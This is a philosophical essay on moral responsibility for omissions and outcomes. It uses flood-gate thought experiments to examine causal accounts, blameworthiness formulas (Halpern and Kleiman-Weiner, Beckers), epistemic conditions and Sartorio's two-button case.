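| What the east keeper does | What would have happened otherwise | Did she cause the flood, on Sartorio's account? |
|---|---|---|
| shuts an open gate | the valley stays dry | yes |
| leaves a shut gate shut | the valley stays dry | yes |
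| shuts an open gate | the landowner shuts it | yes |
| leaves a shut gate shut | she opens it and the landowner shuts it again | no |

So on this account, shutting the gate and leaving it shut differ only when the flood was going to happen anyway.

The tests of causation discussed earlier do not give this result. Let *J* be 1 if John jumps in, *N* be 1 if there are no sharks, and *D* be 1 if the child dies. Then *D* = 1 − (*J* × *N*), which has the same form as the equation for the both-gates flood. John's staying ashore is a cause on the NESS test, because a drowning child and the lack of a rescuer are enough for a death. John could also have avoided contributing to the death by jumping in. The structural thesis therefore implies that he is responsible for the death if he was in a position to know that his choice mattered.

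Changing the equation won't solve this problem. The case of the two snipers, either of whose bullets would have killed the victim, has an equation of the same form if 1 means that a sniper holds fire. To excuse John but not the snipers, a structural account must also represent something else, such as whether the agent started the process that led to the death or removed an obstacle to it. A structural account can include this because it is a fact about causes rather than customs.

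The weak point is the idea of promoting a threat, which Sartorio leaves to intuition. Suppose an engineer refits the east gate so that it shuts at midnight unless the keeper presses a button. The keeper doesn't press it, the gate shuts and the valley floods. On Sartorio's account, the keeper's omission didn't cause the flood if the landowner would have shut the gate anyway. But if the keeper had pulled a lever to shut it at the same moment, she would have caused the flood. It is hard to believe that her responsibility for the flood depends on how the engineer wired the gate.

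Sartorio is less sure about cases with a backup threat. In one, a bystander who wants a man dead lets an assassin shoot him, though the bystander could have stopped the assassin. The bystander doesn't know that a second assassin would have shot the man if the first hadn't. The bystander seems to have caused the death. Sartorio suspects that this judgement relies on the principle that whatever causes a cause of an outcome also causes the outcome. But the principle also implies that the bystander would have caused the death by stopping the first assassin, since that would have brought in the second. Likewise, it implies that John would have caused the child's death by jumping in and provoking the sharks.

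She also suspects that the bystander's malice affects our judgement. A kind bystander might let the assassin shoot because the backup would cause more suffering, and we are less tempted to say that this bystander caused the death. For readers who are not persuaded, she offers a narrower rule, which rules out an omission as a cause only when the agent could not have stopped the actual threat. This rule seems safer for the structural thesis because it still excuses John but doesn't excuse a malicious bystander just because there was a backup killer he didn't know about.

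### Is there a principled difference?

Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, argues that nobody has found a good place to draw the line between John and people like Sam. He describes four cases, each close to the next:

1. There are sharks in the water, and John stays ashore.
2. The sharks are in a pen, but an observer would release them if John jumped in.
3. There are no sharks, but if John seriously considered a rescue, the observer would give him an irresistible urge to stay ashore.
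4. John saves the child, but if he had seriously considered staying ashore, the observer would have given him an irresistible urge to save the child.

If John isn't responsible for failing to save the child in case 1, it is hard to see why penning the sharks or replacing them with an urge would make him responsible. But then it is also hard to see why he should be responsible for the rescue in case 4, which has the same structure as Frankfurt's example. Swenson also objects, more generally, that Frankfurt's example persuades people because Black does nothing and so seems irrelevant to responsibility, but the sharks do nothing either.

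Fischer and Ravizza distinguish case 1 from case 2 because their rule excludes backups that were never triggered, such as the observer's release of the sharks. Swenson replies that the sharks never sensed John in the water either, so the same rule would exclude their attack. Jeremy Byrd proposed excluding only the choices of rational agents. Swenson then replaces the observer in case 3 with a phobia that John doesn't know he has, and doubts that anyone would judge John differently.

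Randolph Clarke draws the line between cases 2 and 3. He thinks people are responsible for an omission only if they would have been able to perform the omitted act had they intended to. Swenson tests this with a case in which Jones votes for candidate A. Another person, Black, would have taken control of Jones if he had intended to vote for anyone else. Clarke's condition implies that Jones is not responsible for refraining from voting for candidate B, though he can be responsible for voting for A, even if he knew that voting for A meant not voting for B.

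Sartorio's theory has a better answer to the general problem. On her view, the sharks' presence stops John's omission from being a cause of the death, whereas Black's presence does not stop Jones's action from being a cause. But in another of Swenson's cases, the observer would have killed John with lightning if he had seriously considered a rescue. John would then have been dead and so would not have omitted to save the child, but the child would still have drowned. On Sartorio's rule, John is therefore not responsible for the death. In case 3, the urge would have made John omit to save the child, so the rule leaves room for him to be responsible. It is strange that John's responsibility should depend on whether an urge or lightning would have stopped him, when neither occurred.

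Philosophers still disagree about whether a causal asymmetry can solve the puzzle. *Causation and Responsibility for Omissions* argues that it can't. Metz (2024), in *Why there are no Frankfurt‐style omission cases*, defends an asymmetry based on preemption, in which one potential cause keeps another from taking effect. An agent who acts preempts the neuroscientist who was waiting to intervene, but when the agent omits to act, the neuroscientist preempts the agent. This would presumably excuse John for the death in both case 3 and the lightning case, though many people think he is responsible in case 3.

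Cyr (2016), in *Moral responsibility for actions and omissions*, objects to Fischer's asymmetry on the grounds that an omission can be identical to an action. Suppose a man deliberately holds still, and this is both an action and an omission to move. If an observer would have stopped him from moving, Fischer's asymmetry implies that he can be responsible for holding still because it is an action, and that he can't be because it is an omission. Cyr extends the objection to Sartorio's version of the asymmetry. Sartorio denies that omissions are a kind of action, since often no particular action can be identified with an omission, but Cyr's objection needs only a few cases where one can.

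Swenson finds it more obvious that John isn't responsible for the death in the sharks case than that Frankfurt's verdict is right, partly because he trusts judgements about beaches more than judgements about brain implants. He admits that someone could instead start from Frankfurt's verdict and conclude that John is responsible. For the structural thesis, it seems better to accept that John isn't responsible and to set a stricter condition on responsibility for omissions than for actions. The omitted act must have been capable of helping to prevent the outcome, given the obstacles that were actually in place. John's swim could not have helped, and neither could a keeper's pull on a lever that had rusted solid. Whether another person's omission counts as such an obstacle is a separate question, and Sartorio thinks that two people's failures can jointly cause what neither causes alone.

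### Does the thesis make people responsible for too much?

Suppose the east gatehouse is unlocked, and a hundred villagers know that the river is rising and that opening one gate will save the valley. Any of them could pull the lever, but they all stay in bed. Each villager meets the conditions of the thesis, even with the stricter condition on omissions. The same reasoning seems to make people responsible for every harm they know about and could have prevented with some money or effort. Duties based on custom could limit this responsibility only by making it depend on convention again, but three other limits avoid that.

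The most familiar limit on responsibility for failing to prevent harm is how much the agent would lose by preventing it. A villager who would have drowned on the way to the gatehouse had no reasonable alternative, but one who would have lost only 40 has a poor excuse for letting her neighbours lose 1,000. Between these extremes, actions and omissions differ again. Most people would excuse a villager who refused to lose 900 to save her neighbours 1,000, but not one who shut an open gate to save herself 900. This difference may explain much of why letting harm happen feels less serious than doing it, even when both cause the harm.

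A limit on how much an agent must give up to prevent harm is harder to apply when the threat recurs. Suppose the river rises every night, and opening the gate is worth giving up 40 each time. After 250 nights, a keeper who always goes has given up 10,000. If the limit applies to each night separately, she must keep going. If it applies to the total, she will eventually be allowed to stop, even though preventing the next flood would require no more of her than preventing the first.

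An agent's responsibility also depends on which harms she could have prevented together. Suppose a keeper has time to save either of two valleys but not both, and each flood would cost 1,000. She can't take both options, so we have to consider the floods together. If we considered each one separately, she would be responsible for a flood whatever she did, because she could have prevented whichever one occurred. If she saves one valley, she isn't responsible for the fact that at least one valley flooded, because that was unavoidable. If she stays at home, she is responsible for the fact that both flooded. The total loss is then 2,000 instead of 1,040, so she could have reduced it by only 960. This limit follows from avoidability itself, and it answers part of the objection, because it means that someone who could prevent any one of a thousand harms, but only one, is not responsible for a thousand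 failures.

The number of other people equally able to help is a weaker excuse. It doesn't divide causal responsibility, because the valley would have stayed dry if any one of the hundred villagers had gone. But it can make staying in bed reasonable. If each of the other 99 has an independent 5% chance of going, the chance that none of them goes is about 0.6%, so a villager who goes prevents an expected loss of only about 6, at a cost of 40. With just one other villager, she would prevent an expected loss of 950. The excuse depends on what the others are likely to do, and it no longer holds if she sees that nobody is on the path.

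Having more people who could prevent a harm can even make it more likely. Suppose all the villagers want the smallest total loss, none can see the others, and all have the same chance of going. None has a reason to change that chance when there is a 4% chance that nobody else will go, because the expected total loss is then the same whether they go or stay. The chance of a flood is 0.16% with two villagers and about 3.9% with a hundred.

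### Heroic responsibility

Some people reject all such limits. *Heroic responsibility*, an entry on the rationality forum LessWrong, defines the term as the responsibility to get a job done no matter what, without shifting any of it to others. The term comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, Harry criticises Hermione for thinking that her job is done once she has told a teacher that other girls are in danger. He tells her that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He does not accept following the rules, trying one's best or someone else being in charge as excuses.

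Under both the structural thesis and Harry's standard, someone else's being in charge doesn't by itself excuse anyone. But suppose a keeper pulls with all her strength on a lever that has rusted solid through no fault of hers. She has an excuse under the structural thesis, while by Harry's standard the flood is still her fault.

An obvious objection is that nobody can meet this standard. There are more problems than anyone has time to solve, so the keeper who can save only one of two valleys is at fault whichever she chooses. The idea can also harm people who already blame themselves for things they can't control. Someone whose friend threatens suicide and says it will be that person's fault could never, under this doctrine, do enough.

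Defenders reply that people can take on heroic responsibility but can't impose it on others. On this reading, people who choose a problem see to every part of it, including the parts that were supposed to be someone else's job. They can still delegate, as Hermione could by telling McGonagall, checking whether the bullying stops, and trying something else if it doesn't. People can also give up when going on would take too great a sacrifice. This is sensible advice, but it restores the limits on how much people must sacrifice and on what one person can do. It also doesn't apply to the villagers who stayed in bed, since they never took on the problem of the flood.

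Another objection is that heroic responsibility is morally neutral. The landowner with the remote control takes heroic responsibility for flooding the valley, since he wants it under water and won't let the keeper's refusal stop him. The same determination can help someone build a civil rights movement or a terrorist organisation. Defenders answer that people should pursue their goals without breaking ordinary moral prohibitions, and should put as much effort into choosing a goal as into achieving it. That would restrain the landowner, but only by adding a view about which goals are worth having and what people may do to achieve them.

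## What must the agent have known?

Suppose that in the either-gate case, the rain falls forty miles upstream while the night is clear in the valley. The gatehouse has no gauge, and nobody telephones to warn the east keeper. She leaves her gate shut, as she does on every dry night, and the valley floods. She is an agent, her choice passes every test of causation, and opening the gate would have saved the valley at a cost of 40. But hardly anyone would blame her, because she had no more reason to open the gate than on any other dry night.

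The keeper fails the fourth condition of the structural thesis, which requires that the agent was in a position to know that the choice mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things an agent may need to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and her alternatives. Philosophers disagree about the details of each. Some think a keeper must foresee the particular kind of harm, such as water reaching the mill, while others think she need only foresee that somebody will be harmed. Neil Levy thinks she must believe she had an alternative. Sartorio argues that someone can be blameworthy even if she knew she could not have done otherwise, as long as this knowledge didn't interfere with her deliberation.

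Responsibility may not require knowledge. In an example of Gideon Rosen's, a man who wants to poison his wife buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners. The man believes the powder is arsenic, but he doesn't know it, because he has no good reason to trust the chemist. His wife dies, and his weak evidence doesn't make him any less blameworthy. If responsibility depends on belief instead, we also have to account for people who are unsure, such as a keeper who hears distant thunder.

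### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure how much difference the agent expected to make. They compare what the agent did with each alternative, using the formula

δ × (*N* − max(*c*′ − *c*, 0)) / *N*

Here δ is how much more likely the outcome was, by the agent's own beliefs, given what the agent did than given the alternative, or 0 if it was no more likely. The costs of what the agent did and of the alternative are *c* and *c*′. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any option, and it controls how far cost counts as an excuse. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative.

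Suppose the east keeper is sure of heavy rain and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the west gate is open. In the both-gates case, she believes opening her gate would lower the chance of a flood from 1 to 0.7, so δ is 0.3. Opening the gate costs 40 and leaving it shut costs nothing. If *N* is 1,000, her degree of blameworthiness is 0.3 × 960/1,000 = 0.288. In the either-gate case, she believes opening her gate would lower the chance of a flood from 0.7 to 0, so δ is 0.7 and her degree is 0.7 × 0.96 = 0.672.

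| What the east keeper believes | Either-gate case | Both-gates case |
|---|---|---|
| heavy rain is certain, west gate 30% likely to be open | 0.672 | 0.288 |
| heavy rain is 10% likely, west gate 30% likely to be open | 0.067 | 0.029 |
| heavy rain is certain, west gate certain to be shut | 0.96 | 0 |
| there will be no heavy rain | 0 | 0 |

The keeper on the clear night belongs in the bottom row. The choice of *N* also matters, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that it is somewhat subjective. If *N* were 50, a cost of 40 would excuse much more, and the figures in the top row would fall to 0.14 and 0.06. They include cost because of cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Whether Tom died depended entirely on whether Bob acted, but we don't usually blame people for refusing to give up their lives.

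The formula never compares the cost of an alternative with the harm it could be expected to prevent. If the west gate has only a 2% chance of being open in the both-gates case, opening the east gate saves 20 on average and costs 40. The keeper is right to leave it shut, but the formula still gives her a degree of 0.0192. The same gap appears on a larger scale in their discussion of the trolley problem, where someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is, on their definition, fully blameworthy for the one death.

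Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness for one outcome at a time, so their measure is closer to outcome responsibility than to blameworthiness in the usual sense. A keeper who lets an empty valley flood to save a town would get a high score for the flood, though she deserves no blame. Unlike outcome responsibility, however, their measure doesn't require the outcome to happen. A keeper who leaves her gate shut gets the same score whether the river overflows or stops an inch below the bank. For a full judgement of moral responsibility, they would add actual causation and the agent's intentions.

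They also do not always take the agent's beliefs at face value. A man who drives after several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may think a drug safe because he was too lazy to read its warnings. In such cases, they use the probabilities that the agent should have had. If the keeper put the chance of heavy rain at 10%, but a glance at a gauge would have made her certain of it, her degree of blameworthiness in the either-gate case rises from 0.067 to 0.672. Most of that degree then depends on which probabilities she should have had, and the formula does not explain how to determine them.

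### Beckers's combined condition

The third row of the table shows another difficulty. If each keeper in the both-gates case is certain that the other's gate will stay shut, each has a degree of 0, although together they could easily have saved the valley. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call a similar result about overfishing "somewhat disconcerting" and suggest also judging the fishermen as a single agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that Frankfurt's Jones has a degree of 0 if he is certain that Black would make him kill the victim anyway, even though Jones intends the death. They add that nobody can really be certain of such things.

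Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, proposes a definition that avoids the result for the keepers. He starts from a general schema on which an agent is responsible for an outcome if:

1. the agent had control over the action;
2. the action caused the outcome;
3. the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible for the outcome by doing something else.

Beckers wants a definition that AI systems can satisfy and use, so he makes the first condition easy to meet. A system controls whatever it does when its program is running correctly. The third condition is circular because it mentions responsibility. He therefore treats it as a placeholder, which earlier theories fill in differently.

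For the second condition, Beckers uses a refined version of the NESS test. It traces causes link by link and requires that some other choice would not have led to the outcome along the same causal path or any part of it. He prefers this test to Halpern's 2015 definition partly because of an example from Rosenberg and Glymour, in which a gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in shooting someone, and they all fire at once. On Halpern's definition, only the leader is a cause, because reversing his decision alone would have prevented the death. On Beckers's test, every member is a cause, and so is each keeper in both versions of the flood.

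Beckers's main argument concerns the third condition. In Braham and van Hees's theory, as he restates it, agents must have failed to minimize the chance that they would *cause* the outcome. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, they must have failed to minimize the chance that the outcome would *occur*. These requirements usually coincide, but he constructs a case in which they conflict.

A bomb has three detonators and two switches. The first detonator works if only switch 1 is on, the second works if only switch 2 is on, and the third works whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin controls switch 2 and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his colleague will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, which makes an explosion certain. His colleague leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes.

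| The assassin's choice | Chance of an explosion | Chance that he causes it |
|---|---|---|
| turn switch 2 on | 1 | 0.4 |
| leave switch 2 off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If he turns switch 2 on, he causes the explosion only if switch 1 is off, because otherwise the third detonator sets off the bomb without him. If he leaves switch 2 off and switch 1 is on, the first and third detonators both work. The first works only when switch 2 is off, so he counts as a cause of an explosion that would have happened anyway. A person trying only to avoid causing the explosion would therefore turn switch 2 on, which guarantees it. Beckers concludes that the chance of the outcome has to take priority over whether the agent causes it.

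But it can't be the only thing that matters, because then nobody in a well-trained firing squad would be responsible for the death. On Beckers's combined condition, an agent who caused the outcome is responsible if, by the agent's own beliefs, some alternative either:

- made the outcome less likely; or
- left the outcome equally likely but made it less likely that the agent would cause it.

The second clause covers the two certain keepers. Each thinks the flood will happen whatever she does, but she could have avoided causing it by opening her gate. The condition also excuses the board member who bargained for a 10% chance of saving the valley and then had to vote for the flood, because every alternative would have made the flood more likely.

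Jones gives a patient a fatal injection after noticing that Smith will shoot the patient if Jones doesn't. Under Beckers's earlier test, Jones is excused. Under the new condition, he can be responsible if we model the case as Beckers models Frankfurt's, with the injection causing the death directly. Withholding the injection would lead to the death through Smith's shot, but the refined test doesn't count this as causing the death, because giving the injection leads to the death along part of the same route. Jones could therefore have avoided causing the death, and the second clause applies to him. But if we add a separate variable for the patient's allergic reaction, the two routes no longer overlap in this way, so withholding the injection counts as a cause and Jones is excused again.

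Beckers turns his condition into a degree of responsibility by adding how much the agent raised the chance of the outcome to a weighted measure of how much the agent raised the chance of causing it. He leaves the weight open. He measures both increases against the option that makes the outcome least likely. If several options tie, he uses the one with the lowest chance of causing the outcome. He leaves out how burdensome the options are, because he thinks that affects blame instead.

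On this measure, an agent's degree of responsibility depends on what she could expect the other person to do. Suppose one keeper opens her gate on 90% of dangerous nights and the other on 10%, and both know this. In the both-gates case, the idle keeper could expect her reliable colleague to open, so she raised the chance of a flood by 0.9 when she left her own gate shut. The reliable keeper raised it by only 0.1 when she left hers shut, because her colleague was unlikely to open. In the either-gate case the figures are reversed. Beckers notes that Kirfel and Lagnado found this pattern in experiments on people's judgements. People assign more responsibility to the person who acted typically when either act alone is enough for the outcome, and to the person who acted atypically when both acts are necessary.

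### Ignorance that is the agent's own fault

In another case, the gatehouse has a river gauge on its wall, but the keeper plays cards with her back to it and never learns that the river is rising. She is as ignorant as the keeper on the clear night, yet most people would not accept her ignorance as an excuse.

Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, asks when an agent is to blame for his ignorance. Suppose Ed is walking in the woods and strays onto private land. He is to blame for his ignorance, and so for the trespass, if the owner had marked the boundary well and Ed carelessly missed the signs, but not if he watched for signs and somehow missed them. Even then he could have known, since he could have checked the boundaries at the local records office before his walk. But walkers have no duty to do that, and Rosen argues that blame depends on what Ed had a duty to know.

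How easily an agent could have found out does not settle whether they are at fault for not knowing. If somebody has slipped a map of the boundaries into Ed's backpack without telling him, he could learn the truth by opening the backpack, but he has no reason to look. But an expert trusted with a dangerous decision may be at fault for missing something very hard to discover.

The responsibility of a keeper who ignored the gauge is derivative, because it depends on her responsibility for something earlier. The moral philosopher Holly Smith calls an act or omission that leaves someone ignorant a "benighting act". A structural account can handle her case by applying its four conditions again at the earlier point. Not looking at the gauge was a choice, the flood depended on it if she would have opened the gate after looking, and she could have looked. She meets the fourth condition only if she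 was in a position to know that not looking could lead to a flood.

### The regress

Suppose she wasn't, because she had forgotten that the gauge was there. She had forgotten because she skipped the outgoing keeper's tour of the gatehouse, and she skipped the tour because she took it for a social visit. At each step, she was ignorant of why her choice mattered. Michael Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy argue that this search for an earlier fault rarely ends where we need it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs their argument from four claims:

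1. People who do wrong out of ignorance are blameworthy only if they are culpable for the ignorance.
2. Ignorance is culpable only if it came from an earlier act or omission performed in full awareness.
3. Full awareness means consciously believing, at the time, that the act is wrong all things considered.
4. All this applies to moral ignorance as well as to ignorance of the facts.

The second claim rests on the thought that nobody can choose directly what to believe, so people are responsible for their ignorance only through things they did or failed to do. It follows that all blame must trace back to an akratic act, in which the agent acts against their own judgement about what to do. Such acts seem rare and are hard to identify, so many ordinary judgements of blame would be mistaken.

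Rosen applies the argument to moral beliefs with the example of an ancient Sumerian lord who owns slaves. Everyone around the lord accepts slavery, and seeing that it was wrong would have taken a moral genius. Rosen thinks the lord does wrong but isn't blameworthy. He then considers a woman who knowingly steals a taxi from a parent waiting in the rain, because other people's interests matter little to her. Rosen describes her as ignorant too, since she doesn't realise how much those interests count, and thinks she also has an excuse if she came to think this way through no fault of her own.

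The east keeper who cares only about her own losses might too, by this reasoning. The structural thesis can resist this, at least for outcome responsibility, because its fourth condition concerns facts about what the choice would do, and she knew that the valley would flood and that she could prevent it. Blame is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about whether it also requires her to grasp how much the farmers' homes matter. Those who tie blame to the quality of a person's will think it doesn't, because in their view leaving the gate shut shows contempt for the farmers even if she sees nothing wrong in it. Others think it unfair to blame people for failing to follow reasons they couldn't recognise.

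An example in Björnsson's *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism* shows how much we would have to give up to accept the argument. Vera knows that a vase might be standing outside a museum door, but thinks she is entitled to risk breaking it because the museum shouldn't put fragile things there. She seems blameworthy for giving too little weight to the damage. But if blame requires akrasia, she is blameworthy only if she had earlier risked reaching a mistaken moral conclusion while believing that the risk was unjustifiable.

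Ignorance of the facts remains a problem for the thesis, because a keeper who doesn't know about the river fails its fourth condition whatever the answer to the moral question. One reply is that she may have known more than the argument allows. People act on beliefs they aren't consciously thinking about. For example, someone may go to a park partly because they believe friends often gather there. A keeper absorbed in her cards can likewise believe that rivers rise after storms. Alexander Guerrero adds that people can be blameworthy if they recognise even a chance that they are doing wrong. This fits the approach of Beckers and of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who treat ignorance as a matter of degree. A keeper who gave heavy rain a 10% chance already believed that leaving her gate shut made a flood more likely, so we don't need to look for an earlier fault. The regress casts doubt only on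 the responsibility of people to whom the danger never occurred.

William FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, stops the regress for some of these people without finding an akratic act. He thinks ignorance is culpable if people had the ability and the opportunity to learn better and failed through vices such as laziness, arrogance or lack of curiosity. His example is a ruthless businessman who thinks his aggressive methods are permissible. Levy objects that we can't reasonably expect the man to correct himself, since he doesn't regard his vices as vices and so sees no reason to change. This objection is weaker against a lazy keeper, who would probably agree that she ought to glance at the gauge.

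In George Sher's example, a mother leaves the family dog in a hot car while she fetches her children from school. A dispute at the school takes hours to sort out, she forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. She shows no vice, she loves the dog, and she couldn't have predicted the delay, yet she seems blameworthy. On Sher's view and similar ones, which philosophers call capacitarian, people can be responsible for what they didn't notice if they should have and could have noticed it. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that the terrible result makes us imagine a lack of concern that wasn't there. But experiments by Samuel Murray and colleagues suggest that people's judgements in such cases depend mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember.

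The capacitarian view fits the structural thesis best, since "in a position to know" already describes an opportunity rather than a state of mind. It stops the regress at a keeper who had the gauge in front of her and could read it, whether or not she ever consciously decided to neglect it. The drawback is that noticing something isn't an action, so on this view a person can be responsible for a flood because of a lapse she did not choose.

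### Is responsibility still structural?

Two keepers can stand in the same causal relation to a flood and differ in responsibility because only one of them could have known about the river. Whether this refutes the structural account depends on which of two notions of responsibility matters. *Responsibility and False Beliefs* (Vallentyne 2011) distinguishes narrow responsibility, which is for the outcomes that agents believe their choices will have, from broad responsibility, which is for the foreseeable outcomes that they actually cause.

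If narrow responsibility is the kind that matters, the structural thesis is much weaker, because only the agent's causal model would count, not what actually depended on her. A keeper who wrongly thinks she is flooding the valley would be exactly as responsible as one who really floods it. Vallentyne believes that blame, in the strictest sense, follows narrow responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner report evidence from Fiery Cushman that people partly agree. People judge how wrong an act is largely by what the agent believed, but their judgements about punishment also depend on what the agent caused.

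Broad responsibility leaves a larger place for structure, because there beliefs can only reduce what causation has established. Vallentyne explores this through "imaginary" outcomes, which an agent expects but which never had any chance of happening. Suppose the east keeper shuts an open gate, knowing that this will flood the valley and do 1,000 units of harm, and has a false belief about some further effect. Suppose also that she was almost certain to leave the gate open, so that we can measure the effect of her choice from a dry valley. Vallentyne's proposal is about how well a choice serves the agent's own interests, but he thinks it is just as plausible for moral value. It then gives these results:

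| Her false belief about a further effect | Believed net harm | Harm for which she is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| the flood will also drown livestock worth 500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| the flood will do 400 units of good downstream | 600 | 600 |
| the flood will save a town, worth 5,000 | a net benefit of 4,000 | 0 |

When the believed and actual effects are both harmful, she is responsible for the smaller harm. When she thinks she is doing good overall, she is responsible for none of the harm. Vallentyne calls the proposal highly speculative. The last row is open to doubt if she could easily have discovered that the town was in no danger, but he assumes throughout that agents are not responsible for their false beliefs.

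Vallentyne argues that agents can be responsible for things they would not have done without the mistake. In his example, a woman runs out into the rain because she wrongly thinks her house is collapsing. Without the mistake, she would have stayed indoors and dry. But she knew that she would get wet and could have taken an umbrella, so she has some responsibility for getting wet.

A defender of the structural thesis can add that beliefs are part of the causal structure. We can give the model one variable for whether the keeper looks at the gauge and another for whether she believes the river is high, with arrows from looking to belief and from belief to her deliberation. The model then shows what she would have believed and done if she had looked, and it includes no rule or custom. On this answer, the two keepers seemed to stand in the same causal relation to the flood only because the first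 model left out how each could have learned about the river.

This answer works for "could have known" but not for "should have known". Rosen explains the duty to know by comparing people with someone of ordinary prudence, who does what is normally required to protect others. If "normally" means whatever keepers in the valley usually do, the fourth condition makes responsibility depend on convention again. A careless keeper could then be excused because the valley's other keepers are careless too.

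The structural account can instead compare the burden of finding out with the harm that finding out might prevent. Suppose looking at the gauge is a burden of 1 unit and the river is dangerous on one night in a hundred. In the either-gate case, if the west gate is 30% likely to be open, a keeper who learns of the danger and opens her gate saves 700 − 40 = 660 units on average. Looking is therefore worth 6.6 units on a given night, so she should look. If the river were dangerous on only one night in a thousand, looking would be worth 0.66 units, and she could reasonably play cards. The comparison also explains Rosen's verdicts. Searching Ed's backpack would take almost no effort, but he has no reason to expect it to reveal anything, while the expert's decision is dangerous enough to justify a lot of research.

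It does not remove every "should". The keeper needs some idea of how often the river is dangerous, and someone has to decide how much trouble she must take for the farmers' sake. Capacitarians derive the duty to notice things from ordinary moral duties, since people can't protect others from dangers they never notice. A structural account that follows them needs a moral standard that can't be derived from the causal model. But that standard need not be a custom, and the thesis already depended on a moral standard, since it treated the flood as avoidable only if a reasonable alternative would have prevented it.

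## Who is responsible when no one alone could have prevented the outcome?

In the both-gates case, the two keepers together could have spent 80 to save 1,000, but neither could have guaranteed a dry valley alone. Under the weaker avoidability condition, both are still responsible, because each could have avoided contributing to the flood. This assumes that each shut gate contributed even though the other was shut too. Carolina Sartorio rejects this assumption for cases of the same form, yet she holds both people responsible. If she is right, an agent can be responsible for an outcome that none of its actions or omissions caused.

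### Sartorio's two buttons

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, imagines a chemical leak that will cause an explosion unless two employees in separate rooms press buttons A and B at the same moment. They have no time to contact each other. Each decides to go on reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In a variant, a machine controls button B, and the button sticks. The employee at A doesn't know this and goes on reading as before. Her argument has four premises:

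1. The employee at A is responsible for the explosion in the original case.
2. His failure to press A did not cause the explosion in the variant.
3. If it did not cause the explosion in the variant, it did not cause it in the original case.
4. Nothing else he did or failed to do caused the explosion in the original case.

It follows that he is responsible for an explosion he did not cause.

Sartorio supports premise 1 by pointing out that if the colleague's failure excused the employee, the employee's failure would also excuse the colleague. Neither would then be responsible, although the plant exploded only because both behaved badly. In the variant, she thinks the employee is lucky. He is responsible for not trying to prevent the explosion, but not for the explosion itself, like John on the beach, who doesn't know about the sharks. The verdict that both employees are responsible in the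 original case doesn't seem to depend on their having a job to do, because Sartorio also cites Tony Honoré's judgement that two huntsmen who independently shoot and kill someone at the same moment are each responsible for the death, and the huntsmen have no such role.

Premise 2 is harder to defend, because pressing A would have helped if B had worked. Sartorio replies that if this were enough to make an omission a cause, almost every omission would cause almost everything that followed it. Suppose Sartorio didn't carry an umbrella to work in Wisconsin yesterday, and a friend's plant died in Argentina today. The plant would have lived if she had carried the umbrella and a man called Larry had been disposed to respond by flying to Argentina and watering it.

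Premise 3 relies on the claim that what the other employee's omission causes doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine is at button B. Similarly, when two rocks hit a window together, the effect of one doesn't depend on whether a person or a catapult threw the other. The main theories of causation support treating the person and machine cases alike. The omission tends to count as a cause in both cases under theories based on sufficient conditions, and in neither under theories based on counterfactual dependence.

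Sartorio proposes that the cause is the employees' failure to press both buttons together. For the gates, this is the fact that *E* × *W* = 0, which holds whenever at least one gate is shut. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the cause is instead that both gates are shut. One shut gate guarantees Sartorio's cause, but she denies that whatever guarantees a cause is itself a cause. For example, suppose Suzy cries because she learns that her grandfather is mortal. He has just died, which guarantees that he was mortal, but his death isn't why she is crying, because she hasn't heard about it.

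This lets her keep the principle that a person is responsible for an outcome only by being responsible for a cause of it, because that cause need not be the person's own act or omission. She argues that each employee is responsible for the joint failure because it depends only on the two employees' bad conduct.

She extends this to elections. Suppose a bad candidate gets 30 votes, a good one gets 20, and 50 people who prefer the good candidate stay at home. Eleven of them could have changed the result by voting. On her view, no single abstention caused the bad result, but the good candidate's failure to get 11 more votes did, and each abstainer may be responsible for that failure. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, each abstainer's degree of responsibility would be 1/11.

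### Why an idle colleague differs from a stuck button

A defender of the NESS test would reject premise 2. Once the leak is under way, one unpressed button is enough for an explosion, so each unpressed button is a cause, whether or not it was stuck. The test then has trouble excluding the umbrella as a cause, at least if the model includes Larry's dispositions. But a structural account of responsibility can allow extra causes as long as its other conditions rule out responsibility for them. The umbrella can be ruled out because nobody was in a position to know that an umbrella in Wisconsin mattered to a plant in Argentina.

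The stuck button is a harder case because the employee at A had every reason to think that pressing A mattered. Sartorio notes that anyone who denies that luck affects responsibility can hold him responsible in both cases and still accept premise 1, but John would then be responsible for the child's drowning. The stricter condition on omissions avoids that result because it requires that the omitted act could have helped, given the obstacles actually in place. A west gate that has rusted shut is such an obstacle for the east keeper. If an idle west keeper also counts as one, each keeper's idleness excuses the other.

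Sartorio holds that the employee at A would still be responsible if his colleague had been certain to do the wrong thing. So uncertainty about whether the colleague would act doesn't explain why the employee is responsible in that case but not when the other button is stuck. She says only that a mechanical failure "somehow" removes responsibility, and that explaining why would take a theory of moral luck. She reports that Derek Parfit seems to have thought the difference between the two cases couldn't matter morally.

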